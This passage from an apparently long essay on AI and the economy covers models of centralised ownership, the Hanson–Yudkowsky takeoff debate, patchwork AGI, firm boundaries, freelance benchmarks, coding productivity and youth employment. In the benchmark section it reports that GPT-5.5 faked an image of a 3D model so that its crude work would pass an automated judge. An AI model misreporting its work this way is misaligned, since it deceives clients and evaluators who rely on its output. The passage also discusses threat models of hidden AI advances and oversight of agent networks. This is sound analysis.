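The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model what would follow. Their model has a head office and two local managers, who might each run a café in the same chain. All three first decide how much effort to put into the business, such as by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so people put in more when they expect to bargain for a larger share of the earnings later. Their bargaining position depends on who owns the premises and the ovens.

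Suppose a manager's extra effort is worth v when the manager and the head office run that one café together. If the head office also controls the other café, the same effort is worth λv, where λ is at least 1 and measures the gain from joint direction. If the manager runs the café alone, the effort is worth αv, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures what the manager can achieve without the head office.

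To divide the earnings, the model imagines the three parties joining the business in random order and pays each of them what they add, on average, when they arrive. Half the time, a manager arrives before the head office and has to manage alone, which is worth something only to a manager who owns a café. One time in six, the manager finds only the head office there. In the remaining third of cases everybody else has already arrived, and the manager's reward is the same whoever owns the ovens. Leaving those cases out, the manager's reward for extra effort is

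λv/6 if the head office owns both cafés

v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns one

Central ownership therefore gives managers more reason to make an effort if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, λ has to be above 1.6, so joint direction must make effort more than 60 per cent more valuable. The head office's own incentives are always at least as strong when it owns the cafés, so meeting this condition is enough to make central ownership better, but central ownership can still be better when λ is lower.

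The result changes if only the local manager knows the neighbourhood and nobody can transfer that knowledge. Owning the second café's ovens then adds nothing unless the second manager is there too, so λ drops out of the comparison. Central ownership would only take away what the managers could earn alone, so local ownership is always better, which is Hayek's argument in mathematical form. Once AI can turn local knowledge into data, the head office can own that knowledge along with the ovens, and the gain from joint direction returns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now find out from the sales data.

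Knowledge can also spread from a chain to its independent competitors. If anyone can copy the chain's skill in purchasing and planning, an independent café could rent an AI worker that has it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where branches depend heavily on one another, which is more true of a railway network than of two cafés.

The managers in the model are people who need a reason to make an effort. An AI worker owned by the firm would not need to expect a share of the earnings, so the main drawback of central ownership would disappear. Part of it would return if the firm rented its AI workers, because the firm and the developer would have to bargain over who benefits from what the workers learned on the job.

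### How many branches the centre can follow

A head office may have access to every branch's records without being able to make use of them all. In a second version of the model there are N branches, and the head office can process information from only K of them. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten branches and α = 0.2, the part in the second pair of brackets is about 1.24. The threshold is also 1.24 if the head office can follow all ten branches, but it doubles to 2.49 if the head office can follow only five. A gain from joint direction of λ = 1.5 is enough with all ten but not with five.

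The formula puts the centre at a disadvantage because it assumes a branch gets nothing from its partnership with a head office that owns it but can't follow what it does. The last column below gives the results if those branches keep the partnership's ordinary value, v, and lose only the extra gain from joint direction.

| Branches the head office can follow | λ needed in the model | λ needed if the other branches keep the value v |
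|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| 9 | 1.38 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

On the gentler assumption, λ = 1.5 is just enough even when the head office can follow only half the branches. Better information processing favours the centre on both assumptions, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the numbers. A small improvement can change who should own the whole chain. In the original model, with λ at 1.5, this happens when the head office goes from following eight branches to nine. But industries differ in λ and α, so they would probably not all reach that point at the same time.

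### Cookies, superstores and the limits of the centre

The best examples of this are decades old. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields ran software at its headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the company had taken decision-making away from the shops. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers rather than store managers decided what each store would stock.

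Retailing as a whole has also become more concentrated. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the four largest firms made less than 15 per cent of American retail sales in the 1970s and make more than 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Other research has found that firms investing heavily in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

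The two companies show that central software can replace local judgement. The market share figures are weaker evidence, because a large chain can also gain share by buying goods more cheaply, even if its store managers decide as much as before. These changes also took decades, so they are a poor guide to how quickly AI could centralise an industry. In an early trial of AI management, Anthropic let one of its models make every important decision for a small online shop, and the shop failed to make a profit.

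Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons some decisions might stay local. People still do better with rare cases, such as the unusual scans that an experienced radiologist recognises. Some decisions can't wait for a distant computer to reply, which is why rovers on Mars have to act for themselves. Competition law can block mergers, privacy law can stop a company from gathering all its data in one place, and many people will want a human judge. Local managers may also do better in turbulent times. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

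One of Hayek's difficulties is that people may have no reason to share what they know, and more computing power doesn't change that. The shipper who knows about the half-empty steamer makes money because others don't, so he has no reason to tell a central AI that works for a competitor. A firm can collect what its own branches know much more easily than what its suppliers and rivals know.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

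One system could run much of the economy only if its developer first got far ahead of everyone else. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the likelihood of such a lead on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky used "foom" for a fast, local leap in which one AI becomes far more capable than anything else. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, though in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) he wrote that the core of his argument would still hold if the leap took two years.

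Yudkowsky expected the leap to be local because he thought AI systems could not easily trade what they learned. If two systems with different designs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and neither can read the other's. He thought it would usually be easier for a new system to learn everything itself. He also believed that intelligence depends mostly on a few deep insights into design, which a small team could find.

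Hanson answered in *Shared AI Wins* (2008) that new technologies begin in many incompatible styles and then settle on common standards, and that groups that share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch. He also thought that even the cleverest design would need a huge amount of content inherited from people. He expected AI to develop as machinery had, with many inventors building on one another's work. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with the steps from gears to the steam engine to railways.

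Hanson looks right about content so far, since today's models learn from huge amounts of human writing. AI systems can also exchange knowledge through text, as they did in the banking experiment with shared notes. But developers still can't usefully average the weights of two models with different designs, as Yudkowsky's apple example would suggest. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* agrees with Hanson about content but thinks Yudkowsky's view better explains how much AI developers throw away. The commenter also suggests waiting to judge most of these questions.

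They also disagreed about how much warning there would be. Hanson said that if the leap took two years and outsiders could see the AI after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that a project might well keep its secret for two years. How much warning there is therefore depends on both how fast the system improves and how much its developer has to reveal.

### General ability from many specialised systems

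AGI might never exist as a single system. In 2019 Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from a combination of many AI services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent. A company might use one service to design a part, another to test it and a third to buy the materials, without any of them having goals beyond its own task.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop this idea into what they call "patchwork AGI". Their example is a financial report that several agents with different skills can produce together but none could produce alone. They would count a network as AGI if it could routinely do this across enough different fields. Financial analysis is a favourable example, because it gained far more from teamwork than any other kind of work in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

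The economic argument for patchwork AGI is that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough. Businesses already do this, but a model specialised for a small trade has the same cost disadvantage as a private model, because too few sessions would share its weights. Specialising agents through different tools and instructions avoids this problem, because they can all run on the same model.

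Tomašev and colleagues write that a network of limited agents could become AGI gradually, as it collects skills, or suddenly, if somebody introduces a coordinator that is much better at finding the right agent for each task. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make it easier to connect agents to tools and to each other. If connecting them takes almost no effort, Tomašev and colleagues think adoption could grow faster than safety work. A sudden change would then need no breakthrough in any single model. But if agents in large groups keep misunderstanding each other, a better coordinator may help less than this suggests.

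### Where one firm would end and the market begin

A company that can copy a good AI worker for any task might seem to have no reason to buy anything from another company. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel discusses this using Ronald Coase's theory of the firm. Coase argued that firms exist because arranging every piece of work on the open market is expensive. An employer would, for example, have to hire everyone again each morning. Firms tend to grow as organising work inside them becomes cheaper. Patel expects copies of one AI to communicate so well that firms will probably become much larger than they are now.

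AI could also make buying from other firms cheaper, since agents can search for suppliers, negotiate contracts and check deliveries. Suppose a manufacturer would spend $50 managing its own staff's translation of a manual, or $80 finding and checking an outside translator. If the translation itself costs the same either way, the manufacturer will do it in-house. But if AI cuts the management cost to $10 and the cost of finding and checking an outside translator to $5, the manufacturer will buy the translation instead. Coase's theory doesn't imply that one company will absorb the economy, because the result depends on which cost is lower after AI reduces both.

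A very large firm also needs an outside measure of whether its plans are any good. Patel borrows this point from Gwern Branwen, who argues that planning inside a firm can beat the market for a while but needs profits and losses to correct it. Suppose a central AI measures a delivery division by the number of parcels it handles. The division's results could improve every month while customers grew more annoyed. In a competitive market those customers would leave, and the firm would lose money even if its internal reports showed improvement.

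A firm that absorbed all its competitors would lose much of this correction. It would also have fewer outside prices to plan with. Ludwig von Mises similarly argued against socialism that planners who own all the machines have no real market in them, and so can't find out what each one is worth. A giant automated firm could simulate a market between its departments. Patel suggests giving more computing power to the departments that perform well, but somebody would still have to choose how to measure performance.

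### Learning in use and the leader's advantage

Customers can currently switch easily between AI developers. Patel points out that a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. A cheaper open model has also caught up with GPT-5, so the developer of a leading model can't count on staying ahead for long.

Patel expects continual learning to change this. The developer with the best model would attract the most useful work and learn the most from it, while its customers would be reluctant to train a new AI worker from scratch. The developer could then raise its prices. Patel compares this to cloud computing, where companies sell similar services but earn high profits because switching between them takes so much time and money.

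However, a lead may not keep growing. Suppose a model's mistakes halve each time its experience grows tenfold. A developer with 60 per cent of the market then has 1.5 times as much experience as a rival with 40 per cent, but its model makes only about 11 per cent fewer mistakes. Many customers might not care. If enough do, the leader's share of experience could eventually reach 90 per cent. Its model would then make 48 per cent fewer mistakes than the rival's, and the rival would struggle to catch up. Whether one developer comes to dominate therefore depends on how much customers care about small differences in quality, as well as on how much models improve with experience.

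Patel also predicts that models will become more varied. There are currently fewer than five prominent "AI minds", all quite similar. If they learn from different customers, one might become much better at insurance and another at engineering. Several developers could then lead in different fields, and businesses would be less likely to share blind spots.

### Which arrangement is fastest

A single general model could enter many occupations at almost the same time, because one upgrade would improve its work in all of them. Specialised systems could start replacing people before AGI exists, but would probably do so one occupation at a time. The earlier start would give institutions some practice. If translators lose their jobs before bookkeepers do, the people running a retraining scheme have time to learn what works, and some translators might move into office jobs that AI can't yet do. They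 would lose that option if a general model took over both occupations in the same year.

The economy can change quickly without one company owning all the AI workers, as long as they run on the same model. A thousand competing firms can install a new version in the same week, just as the branches of one firm can. A monopoly on supplying AI workers could even slow the change down. Suppose an AI worker costs $10,000 a year to run and replaces someone who costs $60,000. A monopolist might charge $50,000, saving the employer only 17 per cent, which may not be enough to justify reorganising an office. Competition could push the price down towards $10,000 and raise the saving to 83 per cent, but only once chips were no longer scarce. After that, the economy would probably change fastest if several rival developers sold general models to anyone who wanted them.

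One giant automated firm would have to enter each industry itself and get new licences, buildings and customers. It could still move faster than established companies that buy AI from its rivals if those companies took many years to reorganise.

### Where institutions could step in

A government can deal more easily with one developer than with thousands of separate systems, because it knows whom to question and which model to test. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on testing a model after training and before release. Patel argues that this moment will lose its importance if the model changes every day, and suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead. Inspections would help only if the developer couldn't hide its most capable system. Hanson's hope for a year's warning had the same weakness.

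A patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that work together more and more closely and can do jobs that none of their members can do alone. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, does not yet include the tools for this. It acknowledges that its system monitors single agents and pairs of agents but does not analyse the network as a whole.

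On the other hand, a network of agents must do much of its work through messages, contracts and payments that outsiders can record. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think it may be easier to govern than a single system whose reasoning nobody can inspect. They would tie every agent to a legal owner and install "circuit breakers", which slow or stop trading between agents when activity rises suddenly, as stock exchanges do in a crash. These controls require someone to run the marketplace. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that economies of agents may also arise spontaneously, with few barriers between them and the human economy. A regulator would then have to add the controls after businesses already depended on the agents.

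### Who gains power

Thousands of AI systems in an economy can still belong to very few owners. One company might provide the model that most of the agents run on, and another might own the coordinator that assigns their work. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme outcome in which the leading AI companies control a large part of the world's cognitive labour. They could then refuse service to a company or a whole country, with much the same effect as a national strike. Carvalho presents this as a risk worth preparing for, not as the most likely future, and says that it depends on how easily competitors can catch up.

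Concentrated businesses can gain political influence long before they reach that point. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that such businesses have more money for lobbying, and that companies whose AI systems search and summarise the news can affect which political arguments people see. Central ownership may also give people less reason to learn skills, because they would have less to bargain with.

*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history not meant as a prediction, describes how this might happen without any all-powerful system. Companies automate one task after another with specialised software. The largest companies have the most data on how to manage a business, so they are the best at starting new businesses, and the economy moves towards "mega-corporations" until regulators break them up. In the story, regulators are more willing to do this than they were in the human era because break-ups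 usually reduce efficiency less.

Copying could make an AI company easier to split up than a steel company. When a court splits up a steel company, each new company gets only some of the mills, whereas every successor to an AI company could keep a complete copy of the model's weights. The successors would still have to divide the chips, staff and customers. If the model improved mainly by learning from customers, each successor would learn more slowly than the original company had. Splitting up a developer would therefore do less harm before its advantage depended on that learning, although regulators would have less evidence at that stage that a split was needed.

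## What jobs, output and adoption show so far

All these arrangements depend on AI workers that can do paid jobs, but today's systems still fail at most of the freelance projects researchers have tested them on.

### Tests on paid work

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, which is part of Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to test AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional, and three evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

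When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met this standard in 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent, almost twice the 8.3 per cent of the company's Opus 4.8. The leaderboard doesn't yet include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Some of this rise comes from a more generous test. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and work for up to 24 hours. A second agent also criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the money ran out.

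An AI agent that succeeds about one time in six may save a client little or no money. Suppose a client always tries the agent first and hires a freelancer if it fails. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, the client saves an average of about $32 in freelancer fees on a $200 project. If the attempt and the time spent checking it cost more than that, the client would do better to hire the freelancer straight away.

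The client also can't leave the checking to another AI system. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake the picture of it. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice.

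AI agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They still can't transcribe music properly, which a skilled person does quickly, but they take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. Employers therefore can't assume that AI will take over the shortest tasks first.

The index leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the projects are also well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. None of the projects requires an agent to learn one employer's habits over six months, which Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI can't do.

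*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI progress comes in jumps, using more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 written tasks. It found little evidence of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes good at a narrow group of tasks. It describes progress as a "rising tide", in which performance improves gradually on many tasks at once. These results are evidence against whole occupations suddenly becoming automatable, though steady progress can still lead employers to make abrupt decisions, as in the example of the 20-step office task.

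### A company that doubled its code

Programming is the best place to look for effects on output, since firms there have used AI longest and most heavily. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

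To estimate how much of this was due to AI, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then adjusted for changes among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. The developer's output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the estimated gain from AI is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or 25 per cent.

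The researchers' main estimate is a gain of 46 per cent, well short of the doubling. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and kept rising with practice. Two stricter methods give gains of only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither is statistically firm. He and colleagues think those methods understate the effect, because they treat the company's general surge in early 2026 as unrelated to AI. The developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so some of the difference may arise because keen or busy people used it more.

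The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on how much its staff could use. Even there, the gain was only about 12 per cent in code repositories started before 2022, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 44 per cent in newer ones. Many banks and insurers run on much older software.

The difficulty shifted to reviewing. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is reassuring, though some faults take years to appear.

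More people at the company were submitting code. If total output grew 3.1-fold and output per active developer 2.1-fold, their number must have grown by about half. Some were probably managers who had written little code before. The company's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

### More code, few extra users

A pull request is an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines later stages of production, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. For developers who had adopted all three, the table compares activity with the level expected without AI.

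| What they counted | Activity as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

They compared each developer with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI use it privately and would have made an unreliable comparison group. With this method, anything else that changed during the year could look like an effect of AI. To check for this, they applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI. They also found no sign that adopters were already speeding up before adopting AI.

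They attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. In a simple version with two equally important inputs, code and human review, doubling the amount of code would raise output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. After the first doubling, more AI workers writing code would therefore add little to output until something else changed.

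The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues tracked, sharply in Apple's App Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and more apps now fail to attract even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor or people don't have time to discover them. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable without attracting new customers.

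Most of these gains are recent. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that found a 3.6 per cent gain in programmers' productivity by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. In a randomised trial that Demirer and colleagues cite, experienced developers were 19 per cent slower with AI. By April 2026, a company that had judged the technology on those results would have had a badly outdated view of it.

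### Fewer openings for young workers

If AI helps experienced staff more than beginners, employers have less reason to hire beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

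Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in the exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire gap among these young workers, its effect would equal only about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample.

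The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals or resignations. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI became less likely to leave over the period. Their pay has hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. People who never get a first job lose the most, and they are easy to miss because companies don't have to announce when they hire fewer people.

The gap is also widening slowly. By the same measure, it grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent 11 months later. It had grown slightly faster over the previous 32 months, by about half a percentage point a month. AI agents improved greatly after July 2025, so if employers had started replacing many young workers with them, the gap should have widened faster than before.

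### Is AI the cause?

Studies of this kind rank occupations by what AI could do in them and then compare employment trends, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains. They don't observe employers replacing people with AI. Comparing younger workers with older ones in the same occupations helps rule out some other causes, because a slump in demand for accountants, for example, should affect accountants of all ages. But it can't rule out a cause that mainly affects beginners, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive.

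Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well in the pandemic year of 2020 because knowledge workers could work from home, so some later decline was likely even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the position of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 30 percentage points since its peak. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 came after employment had returned to its earlier level.

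Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, so trouble in the graduate job market could look like an effect of AI. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation roughly halves the decline in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed, from 18 to 9 per cent. In a second sample, the decline drops from 19 to 6 per cent and is no longer statistically significant. But this adjustment may remove part of the real effect, since AI could hurt graduates because it is good at what universities teach. Among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed also did worse.

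The payroll sample, which contains too many large firms, may not represent the country either. Between 2022 and 2024 it shows a gap of 13 percentage points between the most and least exposed jobs, while a national survey shows a gap of about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Remote work is a serious rival explanation. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and falling employment becomes much weaker after adjusting for working from home. This is plausible because juniors learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff are at home may prefer people who need no training. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same adjustment in their payroll data, the decline for young workers shrank only from 18 to 15 per cent. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank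 teller and receptionist.

The two teams used different records. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. The teams' disagreement may be hard to settle because firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI. The case of the bank tellers is a good reason to doubt that remote work explains everything.

Usage data provide the most specific evidence that AI has reduced young workers' employment. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether people hand over a task or work through it with the model. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. It did not fall in the same way where they mostly work with the model, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly in those occupations. Education and remote work don't obviously explain this pattern.

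Other economists are unconvinced. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* points out that graduates began to lose their advantage in the job market before ChatGPT existed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not the cause. This is weaker evidence against AI's role than it seems, because many exposed jobs, such as office clerk, don't require a degree, and graduates who can't find office work may take jobs that would have gone to others. Still, 85 per cent of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly in recent years, so a general collapse of graduate work seems unlikely.

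### What happens at firms that buy AI

NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study that compares firms instead of occupations. Ramp, which handles company spending, and the workforce data company Revelio Labs studied more than 21,000 American firms. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12 per cent in the two years after adoption. The economist Anders Humlum concludes that heavy users of AI are hiring more than anyone else.

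This is evidence against the simplest prediction, that firms stop hiring juniors once they buy AI. But growing companies have more money for both software and staff, so AI need not have caused the hiring. They may also be taking customers from shrinking competitors. If an accounting firm uses AI to double its clients and hires ten more juniors, while the rivals that lost those clients hire thirty fewer, the study would link AI to higher employment at the first firm even though total junior hiring fell by twenty.

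Companies' own statements suggest more damage. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the employment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That is about one cut for every thousand American knowledge workers. Some executives may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, and others may hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity, so the true number could be higher or lower.

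Freelance markets should react sooner than regular employment, because clients can stop posting projects without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from good news about AI and freelancing. The figures for AI-related projects also don't show what happened to illustrators whose clients now make their own pictures instead of posting the work.

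### How widely and how deeply people use AI

Adoption figures vary widely because they count different things. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7 per cent of firms used AI in September 2023, according to Employ America. The bureau has since changed its question to cover more kinds of use, so a jump between the old and new figures may reflect only that change. A survey of firms also counts a corner shop and a bank with 100,000 staff as one firm each.

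Surveys of people give much higher numbers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 53 per cent of the population were using generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster uptake than the personal computer or the internet had. That figure includes casual use, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe. About half of American workers now use AI in some form, according to studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite.

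A survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos gives more direct evidence of labour substitution. One in five of the 1,106 employed Americans surveyed said AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. The survey doesn't show how much work that is, which could be five minutes of proofreading or half of somebody's job. Still, it is already common for AI to replace people on single tasks, and this can go on for some time before any employer cuts a job.

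National output reflects the building of AI more clearly than its use. Data centres, hardware and networks for AI absorbed 1.4 per cent of American output in the first quarter of 2026, twice the earlier share. Epoch AI estimates that official statistics understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. It estimates that the error could reach 2 points by 2028. That would be a large error in a country that normally grows at 2 or 3 per cent, and economists could miss a good part of an early acceleration. It would still be a small fraction of explosive growth.

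### Revenue as a test of ability

Patel argues that firms would pay trillions for AI that could do knowledge work as people do. If so, AI companies' revenue should indicate how close AI is to doing that.

Li and Bye use a growth rate of fivefold a year, which takes the leading developers' revenue to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and implies about $200 billion a year at the end of 2026. Such figures usually rest on run rates, which scale up a recent month or quarter to a full year, and no auditor has checked them. If the world's knowledge workers earn $20 trillion a year, that $200 billion is about 1 per cent of their pay. By Patel's test, AI is still far from human ability at most knowledge work.

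Programming alone would not earn AI companies trillions of dollars a year at current levels of spending. The software company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or about $10,000 a year. If employers spent that much on each of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, the total would be about $300 billion a year. To earn trillions, AI companies would need customers in many other occupations to spend similar amounts, or the price of an AI worker to approach an engineer's salary.

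Revenue can also understate how much work AI does. If an AI worker costs a tenth of the wages it replaces, AI that brings in $200 billion of revenue could replace $2 trillion of wages. Employment data show no sign of job losses on that scale, and much of the revenue comes from people who use AI alongside their own work or for tasks nobody did before. Revenue also leaves out the value people get beyond what they pay, which Stanford HAI estimates at $172 billion a year for American consumers of generative AI.

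AI companies' revenue growth is more striking than the level of their revenue. Patel expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, and the companies may get there more than three years early. Another two years of fivefold growth would take them to $5 trillion, which is plausible only if AI replaces a great deal of human work. His test should be much more conclusive by the end of 2028, although if revenue levels off, the reason could still be that employers are slow to adopt AI.

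### Which position the evidence favours

Payroll data up to June 2026 count against the expectation that AI would take over white-collar work at once, since dismissals should then have been rising and employment in exposed jobs falling by now. The data are consistent with Patel's forecast of little change until AI workers can learn on the job and a great deal afterwards, but that forecast is hard to test until they can. The best early sign of the larger change would be the entry-level gap widening quickly or spreading to workers in their thirties.

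Surveys show that many people use AI and few jobs are disappearing. This is what we would expect if organisations set the pace of change, but the RLI results would lead us to expect the same. The best agent fails at 84 per cent of the RLI's freelance projects, so employers would have reason to keep their staff even without cautious lawyers or old habits.

Programming already provides some evidence against the four-stage account of diffusion. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI went from writing almost none of the pull requests to about 90 per cent of them in little more than a year, and the company rebuilt its review process at the same time. Factories took decades to make comparable use of electric motors. The example shows how fast a willing organisation can move when it has no regulator to satisfy, but a hospital may move more slowly.

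The GitHub results fit the bottleneck position best, because its supporters predicted that large gains in one task would produce small gains in the final product. It is less clear how long such bottlenecks last. If only people can judge whether software is good enough to release, more AI workers won't help much. But if people check everything only because company rules require it, companies can change the rules, as the company with the doubled output largely did. Demirer and colleagues measured the average across many developers, so they can't distinguish these cases. Repeating their study on teams that let AI review and release code would help. If those teams' releases rose nearly as fast as their commits, the bottleneck was mostly organisational. If releases still rose by only 30 per cent, the cause is something that changing the rules can't fix, such as limited demand for new apps.

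## How fast institutions can respond

A willing company can change how it works in little more than a year because it doesn't need anyone's vote. Legislatures, schools and unemployment offices usually take longer. In past shocks, governments have been able to replace lost incomes within weeks, but moving people whose jobs vanished into comparable new ones has taken decades, and many never found one.

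### Income support within weeks

When the pandemic closed much of the British economy in March 2020, the government had no scheme for paying staff whose employers had no work for them. It announced the "furlough" scheme on 20 March and opened it to employers on 20 April, according to the National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). The tax authority paid 99.5 per cent of claims within six working days, the office found. The scheme eventually paid out £68.9 billion for 11.7 million jobs. Unemployment peaked at just over 5 per cent, according to the office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. In July 2020, official forecasters had predicted twice that level, but they had assumed that the government's employment support schemes would end that October.

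The United States sent money directly to most households under the CARES Act, its pandemic relief law. The first payments went out 15 days after it became law, compared with about 10 weeks for a similar programme in 2008 (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Federal researchers found that 55 per cent of recipients had their money in the first week of payments and 95 per cent within six weeks, as reported in ICBA's *92% of eligible individuals received economic impact payment* (2023).

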